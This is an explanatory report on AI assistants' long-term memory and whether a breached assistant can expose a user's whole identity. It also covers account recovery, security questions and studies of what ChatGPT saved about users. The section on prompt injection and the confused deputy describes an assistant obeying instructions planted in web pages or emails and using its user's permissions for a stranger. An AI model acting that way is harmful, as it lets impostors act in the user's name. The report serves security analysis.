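# AI Assistants with Long-Term Memory as a Single Point of Identity Compromise

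## How assistants remember, and how services check identity

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Copilot from Microsoft. At first, assistants started every conversation with no information from earlier ones. All four products now have long-term memory, so they keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones.

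A single point of identity compromise is one system whose failure lets an attacker impersonate someone in many places. Email accounts are a familiar candidate because many websites send password-reset links to them. An assistant with long-term memory is a newer candidate. It can hold samples of the user's writing, as well as personal facts that some services accept as proof of identity, and it often has permission to send messages or spend money. Engineers built assistants' memory separately from the identity checks that banks, websites and employers use, and judging the risk takes some knowledge of both.

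### How memory works

An assistant's model generates each reply from its numerical weights, which are fixed after training, and from the context, which is the text the surrounding software gives it. A conversation does not by itself change the weights, so long-term memory is ordinary software outside the model. One component saves text to storage, and another retrieves stored text and adds it to the context of a later conversation, where the model processes it along with the user's question.

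Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process in two lines:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M})$$

$$y = G(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}'))$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the bank of memories and $U$ is everything the user supplies in one session, including any attached document or web page. The writer $W$ turns some of $U$ into new entries in the bank. In a later session the user supplies $U'$, the retriever $R$ picks the entries that seem relevant, and the model $G$ produces the answer $y$ from $U'$ and those entries. The union sign is a slight simplification, since commercial products also rewrite and delete entries. In some products the writer is the model itself, which calls a memory tool during a conversation. In other systems a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep, as with Mem0, a memory component for assistants.

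Products differ mainly in what the writer stores and how much of it the retriever brings back. The simplest store is a list of saved facts. ChatGPT's first memory, which OpenAI describes in *Dreaming* (2026), was one. It appeared in April 2024, added entries only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember something. Such a list is easy to read and to correct, but its entries become outdated, and it omits facts that nobody thought to save.

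A periodic summary captures more. Software reviews many conversations, writes a digest of them and adds it to each new chat. An older version of Claude's memory did this every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and some business customers still had that version in late August 2026. The assistant can use the digest without running a search when it answers, but the digest loses detail because months of conversation have to fit into about a page.

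Search over past conversations has the opposite strengths. The transcripts stay whole, and the assistant searches them when needed. For example, a user can ask Claude what they discussed about a project last spring, and the search appears as a step in the chat.

Searching by exact words would often fail, since people rarely phrase a thing the same way twice. Most systems therefore build an index of meaning:

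1. Software cuts the stored text into passages.
2. A second neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into numbers too.
4. The software finds the passages whose numbers lie closest and adds them to the context.

A question about what to pack for Asia can thus retrieve a passage about Singapore even if the two share no words. This procedure is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Claude uses it to search past chats. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that users often cannot inspect such an index. They also describe a cruder method, in which the software includes the most recent past text in a long context.

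Agents that people run on their own machines are at the other extreme of openness. An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks in several steps, using other programs as tools. One of these, OpenClaw, keeps its memory in plain text files that the owner can open in any editor, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. USER.md holds preferences, communication style and relationships, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. Both load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes hold the rest, and the agent searches them both by meaning and by exact keywords, which are useful for finding things like reference numbers. A background job called dreaming moves material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md if it scores well enough and has come up often enough in varied searches.

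### One remark, from chat to later answer

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she is travelling to Singapore in July, an example OpenAI uses. Under the 2024 design, the remark would probably have stayed in that chat unless she had told ChatGPT to remember it. If she had, the model would have added a line to the list of saved memories during the conversation.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, also called dreaming, that reads chat history and gathers context from it without being asked. A much stronger version began to reach paying users in the United States in June 2026. If a user mentions a trip in passing, this system adds it to its notes about her, alongside what it has gathered from other conversations. The remark is then stored in at least two places, the transcript and the notes.

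Nothing more happens until she opens a new chat and asks something related to the trip. The software then selects the relevant notes and adds them to the context with her question, and the model answers using both. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after work. The answer favours wildlife parks and treats strong air conditioning in the hotel as essential, because earlier conversations had shown that the user likes wildlife photography and needs a cool room.

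After the trip, the process is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also gives an example of this failing, in which a user who has returned home asks for take-out that is still open and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

A user who wants an assistant to forget a remark may have to delete it in several places. In ChatGPT, a saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user must remove both, as well as any file or connected app that contains the same information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic also keeps memory entries when a user deletes the conversation they came from. In Copilot for work, a user can clear what the software has inferred from old chats by turning off a setting, but Microsoft restores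 the inferences if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days.

### What the main assistants use

By the second half of 2026 each of the four companies combined several of these methods. Their own help pages, among them Google's *Personal Intelligence* and Microsoft's privacy guide to the consumer version of Copilot, give this picture:

| Assistant | What it keeps about the user | What else it can draw on |
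|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories; a summary that a background process keeps up to date | Past chats, files in the user's library, connected apps such as Gmail |
| Claude | Short topic files, written during the chat | Past chats, by search, on paid plans |
| Gemini | Instructions and preferences the user asks it to keep | Past chats; Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, if the user connects them |
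| Copilot (personal accounts) | Saved memories; earlier conversations | Activity in Bing, Edge and MSN |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (work accounts) | Saved memories; custom instructions | Inferences from past chats |

Claude's topic files date from August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Cowork, the company's agent for longer office tasks, would also use the same memory when it runs in the cloud. A user who has once explained who her manager is can then ask for an update addressed to that manager without explaining again. Anthropic leaves sensitive subjects such as health out of memory unless the user opts in, and it bars a few items altogether, including government identity numbers.

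Gemini makes the most use of information that the user never told the assistant. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a request for restaurants near "my hotel". Gemini searches the user's email for the reservation and the flight, and estimates the user's taste from earlier restaurant bookings. The model can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over, so a step called context packing first selects and condenses the relevant parts. Gemini's inferences are sometimes wrong. For example, if a user bought heavy-metal concert tickets as a present for a brother, the system might take the user for a fan.

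These connections to other Google apps are off until the user turns them on. In July 2026 Google was still releasing the feature in stages as a beta, and it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Turning it off has the same complication as elsewhere, because Google tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app that contains it.

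Microsoft uses the name Copilot for two rather different products. On personal accounts, Copilot and Microsoft's search engine, browser and news site can share what each has gathered about a person's interests. At work, Microsoft stores Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. An administrator can search for most of them and delete them, but cannot restrict what kind of information is stored. In a notice, Microsoft scheduled the general release of personalisation from chat history at work for mid-September to late October 2026.

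Memories can also move from one company to another, and Gemini has accepted them from rival assistants since March 2026. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) explains that the user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant and copies its summary of her into Gemini. Gemini then has the same key facts, such as a sibling's name or the town where she grew up. A second tool imports the whole chat history as a single file.

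### How services check identity

Security engineers distinguish three operations that people treat as one in everyday speech. In identification, a person states who she is or which account is hers, for example by typing a customer number. Authentication checks that claim. Authorisation determines what the person may then do. For example, a bank may let one account holder see a balance and another move money out.

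*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard American reference on authentication. It describes authentication as establishing that a claimant controls the secrets that belong to an account. This gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same as last week's, but it doesn't establish who that visitor is, and the account may carry a pseudonym. Connecting an account to a real person is a separate process called identity proofing, which usually happens once, at enrolment.

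One party can check a person's identity while another relies on the result. When a shopper signs in to an online shop with a Google account, Google checks the password or key and tells the shop whether it is valid. The shop is the relying party, the one that must decide whether someone is who she claims to be. A person can also be a relying party. An accountant who receives an email in a client's name asking for a copy of a tax return must decide whether the client sent it, usually with less evidence than the shop has.

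Evidence for a claim comes in three kinds, which engineers call factors:

- something the person knows, such as a password
- something the person has, such as a phone or a small hardware key
- something the person is, such as a fingerprint or a face

Knowledge-based authentication, which asks for personal facts such as a first pet's name or a recent purchase, tries to use the first factor. Unlike a password, these facts were not created to be secrets. Temoshok and colleagues also limit the use of fingerprints and other biometrics, accepting a match only together with a physical device.

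Temoshok and colleagues sort logins into three levels of assurance. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two different factors, and the service must at least offer a phishing-resistant option. Phishing means luring people to a fake site where they type their secrets. A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, uses a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site, so people have nothing useful to type into the fake one. The highest level requires such a key, stored in hardware from which nobody can copy it.

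After a successful login, the service issues a session secret so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every click. This secret is commonly a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser, and the service accepts it as a sign that the same person is still there. Anyone who obtains a valid session secret may be able to continue the session without the password. The guidelines therefore recommend a fresh login after 30 days at the lowest level, 24 hours at the middle level and 12 hours at the highest.

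Account recovery lets people back into an account when they have lost their normal means of login, and it is often less secure than normal login. A login check can require a key or a phone, but recovery has to accept something else because the key or phone is gone. The service may have issued a recovery code in advance, which is good evidence of identity, but people lose codes that they have to store for years. The service must then rely on what a locked-out customer probably still has: access to an email inbox, a phone number that can receive text messages, or the ability to answer a help desk's questions about her life. Refusing all of these would shut out honest customers, who vastly outnumber impostors on most days.

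Recovery normally ends with a new password or key that works as well as the old one, so an account is only as secure as the weaker of its login and recovery processes. If a website requires a passkey at login but replaces a lost passkey for anyone who clicks a link in an email, then anyone who controls the owner's email account can get in. A service can strengthen recovery by requiring both a saved code and a second factor, or by imposing a waiting period and alerting the owner through every channel it has. Each of these measures also makes recovery harder for owners who really have lost their phones.

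### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Login checks are meant to stop people who pretend to be the user. Assistants add another problem, because they act for the real user while reading text that strangers wrote.

A language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on in the same form, as text in its context. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In a harmless case, the owner of a baking website might add a line asking AI models to end any summary of the page with a joke about ducks. A visitor who asks her assistant to summarise the recipe then gets a summary that ends with a duck joke, because the assistant treated the owner's line as part of her request. Piet and colleagues describe this as a mix-up between two channels, one for instructions from the user and one for data from outside.

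A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority on their behalf. The idea is an older one from computer security and does not require AI. For example, an office might allow only its reception software to post on the digital noticeboard. Each morning, the software copies the text from the "reason for visit" box at the front desk to the board. If a visitor types a limerick into the box, the software posts it, even though the visitor has no right to post. The noticeboard checks permissions correctly, because the reception software is entitled to post, but the check cannot establish whose wish the post carries out.

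An assistant can be in the same position as the reception software whenever it reads outside text and holds permissions from its user. Piet and colleagues use the term in this sense for an agent that works with the user's credentials and authority. A stranger with no login writes a message, and the agent reads it and does what it asks. Every service involved then treats the agent's requests as coming from an authorised program.

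## The argument that one assistant can expose a whole identity

An attacker can impersonate someone by tricking her assistant into misusing its permissions. A much older method is to learn enough about her to be taken for her. Assistants with long-term memory make both possible through one account, which is the basis of the argument that they are a single point of identity compromise. Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on AI and, more than one might expect, on how banks, help desks and relatives check who they are dealing with.

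### What counts as a single point

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its breakdown alone brings down the system. Li, Wang and Sun applied the phrase to email inboxes in *Email as a Master Key* (2018). *User Account Access Graphs* (2019) generalized the idea by modeling the links between all of a person's accounts, since people can often reach one account through another by using account recovery, a password manager or one login for several sites.

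A small calculation shows why the links matter. Suppose a site asks for a password and a texted code. Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), write such a rule as

$$X \Leftarrow P \wedge S$$

where $X$ is access to the account, $P$ is the password, $S$ is the texted code, and the arrow means that the things on the right are enough for the thing on the left. If the site also lets people reset a forgotten password with a texted code, then $P \Leftarrow S$. Putting $S$ in place of $P$ gives $X \Leftarrow S \wedge S$, which is just $X \Leftarrow S$. The login page asks for two things, and one of them is enough to get the other.

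The same bookkeeping works for an assistant if it covers facts, writing samples and permissions as well as codes. Let $F(c)$ be everything an attacker gains when system $c$ fails, including whatever those gains open in turn. Each relying party $r$ accepts certain combinations of evidence, and $A_r$ is the collection of those combinations. The reach of the failure is then

$$\text{reach}(c) = \{\, r : \text{some } a \in A_r \text{ satisfies } a \subseteq F(c) \,\}$$

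The reach of a failure is the list of banks, websites, employers and acquaintances who would take the attacker for the user without any further break-in. For example, a clinic receptionist who accepts a name and a date of birth as proof of identity is within reach if the compromised system holds both. A system is a single point of identity compromise if the reach of one failure includes several unrelated relying parties.

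On this definition, a theft of private information is not necessarily an identity compromise. Stealing a diary does harm, but the thief can't use it to impersonate the owner unless someone accepts its contents as proof of identity. A single fraudulent order placed through a hijacked assistant doesn't qualify either, because it deceives only one shop. Whether a theft qualifies also varies from person to person. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues point out in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (2022) that the connections between accounts are specific to each user's setup, so generic advice rarely fixes the resulting problems easily.

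### The four premises

The argument about assistants can be set out like this:

1. The assistant's memory holds the facts and habits by which others recognise the user.
2. Some relying parties accept those facts and habits as proof.
3. The assistant holds authority to act for the user.
4. One breach reaches all of this at once.

The first premise is true only if the memory is accurate, reasonably current and specific to one person. A note that the user is vegetarian and writes Python fits many people. To capture the user's habits, the memory must also contain samples of the user's own words. Transcripts keep these, but a list of saved facts mostly loses them because it reduces the user's remarks to short third-person notes.

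The second premise concerns relying parties and has little to do with AI. It already looks weak for websites. Li and colleagues found that 11 of 239 sites would reset a password using security questions alone. In a smaller sample of large sites in 2024, Wang and colleagues found one that still used a question, and it also required access to the owner's email. Security questions have a poor record for reasons that predate assistants, so the premise depends mainly on phone lines, help desks and people who know the user. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) describes a more indirect route, in which a tool links the personal information inside one account to the reset checks of others, so a fact that is useless at the first site may help pass a check at the second.

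The third premise concerns the assistant's authority, which must be broad and standing for the argument to hold. An assistant that can only read a calendar cannot write to the user's employer, and one that must ask the user before sending each message is less useful to an attacker than one that can send messages without asking. Some assistants can also spend money.

The fourth premise is true of some breaches and false of others. ChatGPT now shows users a summary of what it remembers, and OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail on a subject. Both work for whoever is logged in, so an attacker with a stolen login can reach nearly everything. An attacker who instead hides an instruction in a web page is limited to what the model can retrieve in that session and what its tools then allow.

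These premises don't form a simple chain. With $p_1$ to $p_4$ for the premises and $C$ for the conclusion, the argument has this shape:

$$C \Leftarrow p_4 \wedge \big( (p_1 \wedge p_2) \vee p_3 \big)$$

The argument has two branches, one based on what the assistant knows about its user and the other on what it is authorized to do for them. Either is enough if a single breach gives an attacker that knowledge or authority and enough relying parties accept it. Showing that banks no longer accept personal facts as proof of identity would refute only the first branch.

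### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

The best evidence on the first premise comes from ChatGPT histories that users gave to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each had obtained a copy of their history using the right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The copies recorded every use of the memory tool, so the researchers could match each saved entry with the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 messages, about eleven for each entry.

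The researchers searched the messages that triggered each saved memory for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". They found them in 84 cases, or 4%, all from 25 people. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without an explicit request. A search for set phrases will miss some indirect requests, so the true figure may be a little lower, but a second study found much the same. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched in four languages and allowed for misspellings, and still classed 95.36% of the entries as automatic. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of saved memories as relying on strong cues. Because ChatGPT saves so much automatically, users cannot work out what an intruder would find by recalling what they asked it to save.

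Dash and colleagues then labelled what the entries contained. The last column refers to the 65 people who had any.

| Content | Share of entries | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Data the GDPR protects specially, such as health | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The column for people matters more here because an impostor needs only one useful entry about a person. ChatGPT had stored the names of 63% of these people, economic details about 62% and health information about 35%. OpenAI says in its help pages that it trained the model not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

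The largest figure in the table, for psychological entries, is the least useful for judging identity compromise. These entries were mostly desires, with far fewer intentions and emotions. A typical one records that the user wants to work on self-regulation, which no call centre asks about to verify identity. Mentioning the right worry might make a message more convincing to a friend, but that is different from passing an identity check. The 28% figure for "personal data" doesn't show how many entries would satisfy a bank either, because the term is a legal category and the researchers did not count previous addresses, first pets or recent purchases.

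The entries were mostly accurate, which supports the premise. A judge model rated 77% of them as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, another 14% as reasonable inferences, and the remaining 9% as having weak or no support. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the information came from an uploaded file that the judge could not read.

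These results have several limits. The participants were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 58 of the 80 were men. Those with any entries averaged about 32 each, compared with about nine in Zaman and Hoque's data, where people needed only a handful of messages to qualify. The labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When two researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other on personal data 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure. They agreed with the model on psychological content 93% of the time.

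Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, but most of these are an age, a gender or an occupation. The model that labelled these 2,899 entries as disclosures also scored at least 1,600 of them as "no risk". This weakens the finding as evidence about medical privacy, but the entries are still informative about identity, because age and occupation help an impostor more than a minor ailment does. Software had removed names and places before the analysis, so the study could not measure how often ChatGPT stored them.

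Both studies also describe a list of saved memories that is no longer ChatGPT's default. Zaman and Hoque write that OpenAI had replaced it with the summary by September 2026 and that, as far as they could tell, the data users can download no longer included memory entries. Researchers would need another way to repeat the work. The newer system probably holds more than the list did, and results from Dash and colleagues give some indication of how much more. They trained models to imitate ChatGPT's choice of memories and ran them on thousands of messages, including ones that ChatGPT had passed over. The models produced far more entries, and the share with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

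Neither study tested whether anyone could recognise the users by their habits, although there was plenty of writing to work from. The median user in Zaman and Hoque's sample had written 427 messages in 75 conversations. The part of the first premise about facts therefore has decent support for regular users, at least for names, work and circumstances. Counting memories cannot show whether these are the facts that relying parties ask for.

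### Rewording a question so that it reveals less

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool designed to keep sensitive entries out of an assistant's memory. It predicts what an assistant might remember from a message, warns the user, and suggests a rewording that keeps the question but removes the reference to the user. For example, if a user writes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", the tool suggests asking what strategies there are for quitting cannabis.

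The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had produced memories, using one model with extra training on the task and another given only ten worked examples. GPT-4o judged the rewording less revealing in 94% of cases for the trained model and in all cases for the other. Two of the researchers, judging by hand, put the figures at 100% for the trained model and 96% for the other, and found that the answers stayed useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

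That is encouraging for a test of three dozen messages, but the test compared wordings and did not measure whether ChatGPT saved fewer memories afterwards. Rewording also works best when personal details are incidental to the question. Someone who wants a cover letter has to supply her name and work history, which would be useful to an impostor. And if a user successfully rewords everything, the assistant stores little about her, so she could turn memory off instead with less effort.

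### Other systems in the same position

People already depend on several central accounts and records, and an assistant is easier to judge beside them.

| System | Content | Authority | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | Years of letters, receipts and statements | Receives reset links; sends as the user | Login, of a strength that depends on provider and user |
| Password manager | Passwords, sometimes backup codes | Opens the listed accounts directly | Usually encryption and a master password |
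| Phone number | Almost nothing | Receives codes and calls | The mobile operator's checks before it moves the number |
| Data broker's file | Addresses, relatives, guessed interests | None | The broker's own security and choice of customers |
| Assistant with memory | Facts, plans, the user's own words | Whatever the user has connected | Login, plus the model's resistance to planted instructions |

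Someone who controls a person's email or phone number can often log in to that person's other accounts. Wang and colleagues tested 50 major sites between August and October 2024 by creating accounts, pretending to forget the passwords and recording what each site then required. Of the 49 sites that allowed login with a single factor, 44 accepted access to the owner's email as sufficient, and 31 accepted a texted code. Two-factor login reduced this risk considerably, but of the 33 sites that offered it, six still let in someone who had only the email account, and nine let in someone who had only the texted codes. A phone that could receive the codes, run the authenticator app and open the inbox was enough at all 33.

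Paul (2026), whose test on Claude exposed his own name, employer and security-question answers, writes in *The Memory Heist* that AI memory holds more information than most password managers do. He may be right about the amount of information, but a stolen password works as soon as someone types it, whereas an attacker who knows a person's hometown still has to use it to persuade somebody. A breach of a password manager can also be worse than its owner realises, because many sites issue backup codes for use when an authenticator app is lost, and a person who stores these with her passwords has put both factors in one place.

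Of these systems, a data broker (a company that collects and sells information about people) is most like an assistant that has memory but no tools. The assistant's information comes from the user herself, whereas a broker's file covers people who never signed up for anything, and parts of it may be old or about someone else.

It is harder to rank accounts by how well they are protected. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an optional setting, introduced in April 2026, that requires a passkey or a physical key, turns off passwords, and disables recovery by email or text message. OpenAI's support staff cannot let a locked-out user back in. A ChatGPT user who enrols may well have a stricter login for ChatGPT than for her email. But *SoK* (2024), a survey of web login by Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues, argues that attackers will put more effort into an account as more credentials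 depend on it.

No login setting deals with the other half of the assistant's entry in the table, which is that the assistant may follow a stranger's instruction while its owner is properly logged in. Of the five, only the assistant has this weakness. A phone number does not process web pages, and ordinary email software displays text from strangers without carrying out the requests in it.

### Memory, tools, and both

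Suppose an architect has used an assistant for a year without connecting it to anything, so it can only answer questions. An intruder who reads its memory learns about her clients, her employer, her sister's wedding and how she writes. Whether that makes the assistant a single point of identity compromise depends entirely on the second premise. If her bank requires a passkey and her colleagues confirm requests by calling her back on a known number, the intruder can get into almost nothing else, though she has still suffered a serious loss of privacy. If her phone company accepts a few biographical details as proof of identity, the intruder could get into her phone account and, from there, every site that accepts a code sent to her number.

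Now suppose that her assistant has no memory but has permission to read and send her email. On the figures above, an attacker with free use of that permission could get into most ordinary websites where she has an account, so email access alone is enough for this assistant to meet the definition easily. An assistant that could only draft replies in one folder would expose much less, and an attacker who can only influence one task gets less than one who has the login. The lack of memory also protects her less than it seems to, because the assistant can search her inbox, which is a record of her life.

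With memory and tools together, the reach includes everything in the previous two cases and something more. Her accountant receives a request for last year's tax return. He makes two checks, perhaps without thinking of them as checks: the message came from her real address, and it mentions the extension she is building and calls him by the nickname she always uses. If $A$ is the event that an impostor passes the first check and $B$ the event that he passes the second, then

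$$\Pr(A \cap B) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(B \mid A)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an impostor passes each check one time in ten. If the checks fail independently, he passes both one time in a hundred. But if he gets the address by breaching the assistant, he gets the background as well. $\Pr(B \mid A)$ is then close to one, so he passes both about one time in ten, and the accountant's second check adds little to the first. Human relying parties are the most vulnerable to this because they tend to judge a message by how well its details fit together.

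### Is this any worse than email, or than what has leaked?

A sceptic can reply that email has been a single point of compromise for years, and for websites this is correct. Li and colleagues found in 2018 that someone who could only read the owner's inbox could take over accounts at 81.1% of the sites they examined. No collection of remembered facts gives access to nearly as many. The inbox also contains many of the same facts, so an intruder could piece together the owner's life from old messages, and an assistant's summary mainly saves them time.

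An assistant's memory adds to the risk when access to email alone isn't enough to take over an account. In Li and colleagues' study, financial sites were the exception because they usually combined several kinds of evidence for recovery, which could include private information such as a card number. The sample had only six such sites, but they suggest measuring how many more accounts an attacker could take over with both the inbox and the assistant's memory than with the inbox alone. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues set out to measure this difference. It could be small, particularly where a company keeps the most useful items out of memory, as Anthropic does with government identity numbers in Claude's memory.

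A user's email and ChatGPT accounts are often connected in a loop, which the sceptic's comparison leaves out. Unless she has turned on the stricter setting, an attacker who controls her email may be able to recover her ChatGPT account. If her inbox is connected to ChatGPT, an attacker who controls that account can read her email. *SoK* notes that users often chain or loop their accounts and underestimate how much one depends on another. When each account gives access to the other, an attacker can start with whichever is less well defended. Connecting an assistant to an inbox therefore gives attackers a second way to reach the email, which a strong email password does not protect.

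The other common reply is that most personal facts have leaked already. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker may know a person's name, date of birth, driving licence number and social security number, and they do not count any of these as a security factor. The assistant's copy of such facts makes almost no difference, and a relying party that accepts them as proof of identity is vulnerable whether or not anyone uses AI.

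A database stolen some years ago would not include recent facts, such as which builder the architect hired in spring or that she is preparing for a job interview this week. An assistant's memory does hold such facts, and OpenAI designed its newer system to keep them up to date, which would help an impostor as much as it helps the user. How much this matters depends on who is checking the person's identity. Some banks ask about a recent purchase, and a colleague makes a similar check informally when he finds a message convincing because it mentions last Tuesday's meeting. Leaked facts also don't give an impostor permission to act for the architect. Knowing her date of birth isn't enough to send mail from her address, but an impostor could do so without it through an assistant that has permission to send her mail.

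## Personal facts as proof of identity

An impostor who knows the architect's date of birth can call her phone company and recite it, though he can't use it to send mail from her address. Whether the company accepts him as the customer depends on what else it asks. Knowledge-based authentication assumes that the real customer knows the answers and that nobody else does, and neither assumption has proved reliable.

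### Three kinds of question

A static question asks for a fact that should never change, such as the name of a first pet. The customer answers it when she opens the account, and the service later compares a caller's answer with the stored one. This assumes that she will remember the fact for life and that few people outside her family ever learned it. The comparison does not test whether the stored answer is true. If she said her first pet was named Tuesday, a caller must answer "Tuesday" even if the pet had a different name.

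For other questions, the service or a company it pays uses a file about the customer to ask, for example, which of four streets she used to live on. She doesn't have to set anything up in advance, and she can't weaken the check by making up an answer. The method depends on only she and the keeper of the file being able to connect those facts with her name, but former landlords, ex-husbands and data brokers can too. A stranger who guesses at random also has a one in four chance of picking the right street.

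A service can also ask about recent activity, such as the shop where a customer last used her card, and check the answer against its own log. Each answer goes out of date within days, so an old stolen database doesn't contain it. The service assumes that nobody else knows the answer, which is reasonable for strangers but much less reasonable for a spouse or anyone who can see the receipts in her inbox.

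### What Google learned from its users' answers

The standard measurements concern static questions. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) analysed the questions Google used for account recovery. According to conference slides by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, the data included hundreds of millions of answers, with more than 100,000 in every group analysed, and about 11 million recovery claims from 2013.

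To measure guessing, rank the answers to a question from the most common to the least, and let $p_i$ be the share of users who gave the $i$-th. An attacker who knows this ranking, but nothing about the particular user, does best to try the answers in order. With $n$ guesses his chance of success is

$$\lambda_n = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

For English speakers' favourite food, $\lambda_1$ is 19.7%, the share who answered "pizza". That figure and most of those below come from *New Research*, Google's announcement of the results (Bursztein and Caron, 2015). The frequent-flyer figure comes from a 2016 blog summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*.

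| Question | Users | Guesses | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English speakers | 1 | 19.7% |
| Frequent-flyer number | English speakers | 1 | 4.2% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish speakers | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic speakers | 10 | nearly 24% |
| City of birth | Korean speakers | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean speakers | 10 | 43% |

A random six-digit code, by comparison, gives a stranger one chance in a million per guess. An attacker can also get the ranking roughly right without Google's data. The researchers asked 1,000 people two of the questions through a crowdsourcing service, in less than a day and for $100, and the replies were a very good guide to Google users' answers.

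The 4.2% is the strangest figure in the table, since airlines give every member a different frequent flyer number. It comes from people who typed something other than their real number. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted to giving false answers said they did so to make them harder to guess. (Google's announcement gives this loosely as 37% of people.) This backfired because people invent similar answers, so the same false ones turned up in many accounts. Bonneau and colleagues found that, partly for this reason, the questions were weaker than the real distribution of surnames would suggest, and far weaker than user-chosen passwords.

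False answers are also harder to remember. Users who had registered a "first phone number" whose length didn't match any normal American format were less likely to recall it later. Overall, about 40% of English-speaking users in the United States and 56% of French users failed to recall their answers during account recovery. By comparison, codes sent by text message worked about 81% of the time and codes sent by email about 75%.

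Some facts also change. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* gives the success rate for the favourite food question as 74% after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. The questions that should be safest had the lowest recall rates. American users recalled their father's middle name 76% of the time and their first phone number 55%, but their library card number only 22% and their frequent-flyer number 9%.

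These figures are not rates of account theft. Most companies limit the number of guesses, and Google treated a right answer as one signal among several, used when text messages and backup email addresses had failed. The data are also more than a decade old and come from one company. The pattern probably still holds elsewhere, because it comes from how people name their children and what they like to eat.

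### How much a right answer proves

A service that hears a right answer should become more confident that it is dealing with the real customer. How much more depends on the likelihood ratio:

$$L = \frac{\Pr(\text{right answer} \mid \text{customer})}{\Pr(\text{right answer} \mid \text{impostor})}$$

The service multiplies its earlier odds that the caller is the real customer by $L$, so a correct answer leaves the odds unchanged when $L$ is 1. For frequent-flyer numbers, customers were right 9% of the time and a stranger with one guess 4.2% of the time, which makes $L$ about 2. (This is rough, as the two rates may come from slightly different groups.) A correct answer would therefore raise odds of ten to one in the caller's favour to about twenty to one, but a service that required one would turn away 91% of its real customers.

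Asking two easy questions works better. Bursztein and Caron analyzed the two that users remembered best, although Google never asked more than one. Users recalled their city of birth 79% of the time and their father's middle name 74% of the time. An attacker with ten guesses had a 6.9% chance of getting the city and a 14.6% chance of getting the name. They estimated that a customer would answer both correctly 59% of the time and an attacker 1% of the time, so $L$ is about 59. Two correct answers are therefore respectable evidence that the person is not a stranger, but requiring both would shut out about two customers in five.

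The joint figures are the single-question figures multiplied together, which assumes that answering one question correctly doesn't affect the chance of answering the other correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger working from a list of common answers, but bad for someone who has researched the family.

### Impostors who know their victim

In *What's in a Name?* (2010), Bonneau, Just and Matthews use the term "trawling attacker" for a stranger who tries many accounts and doesn't care which ones he gets into. They found that personal questions are significantly weaker than passwords even against this kind of attacker. A targeted attacker researches one particular person. Schechter, Brush and Egelman tested something close to a targeted attack in *It's no secret* (2009). They had people answer the personal questions then used by AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and asked their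 acquaintances to guess the answers. According to Bonneau's 2010 talk on *What's in a Name?*, friends and family guessed the answers to about 25% of the questions.

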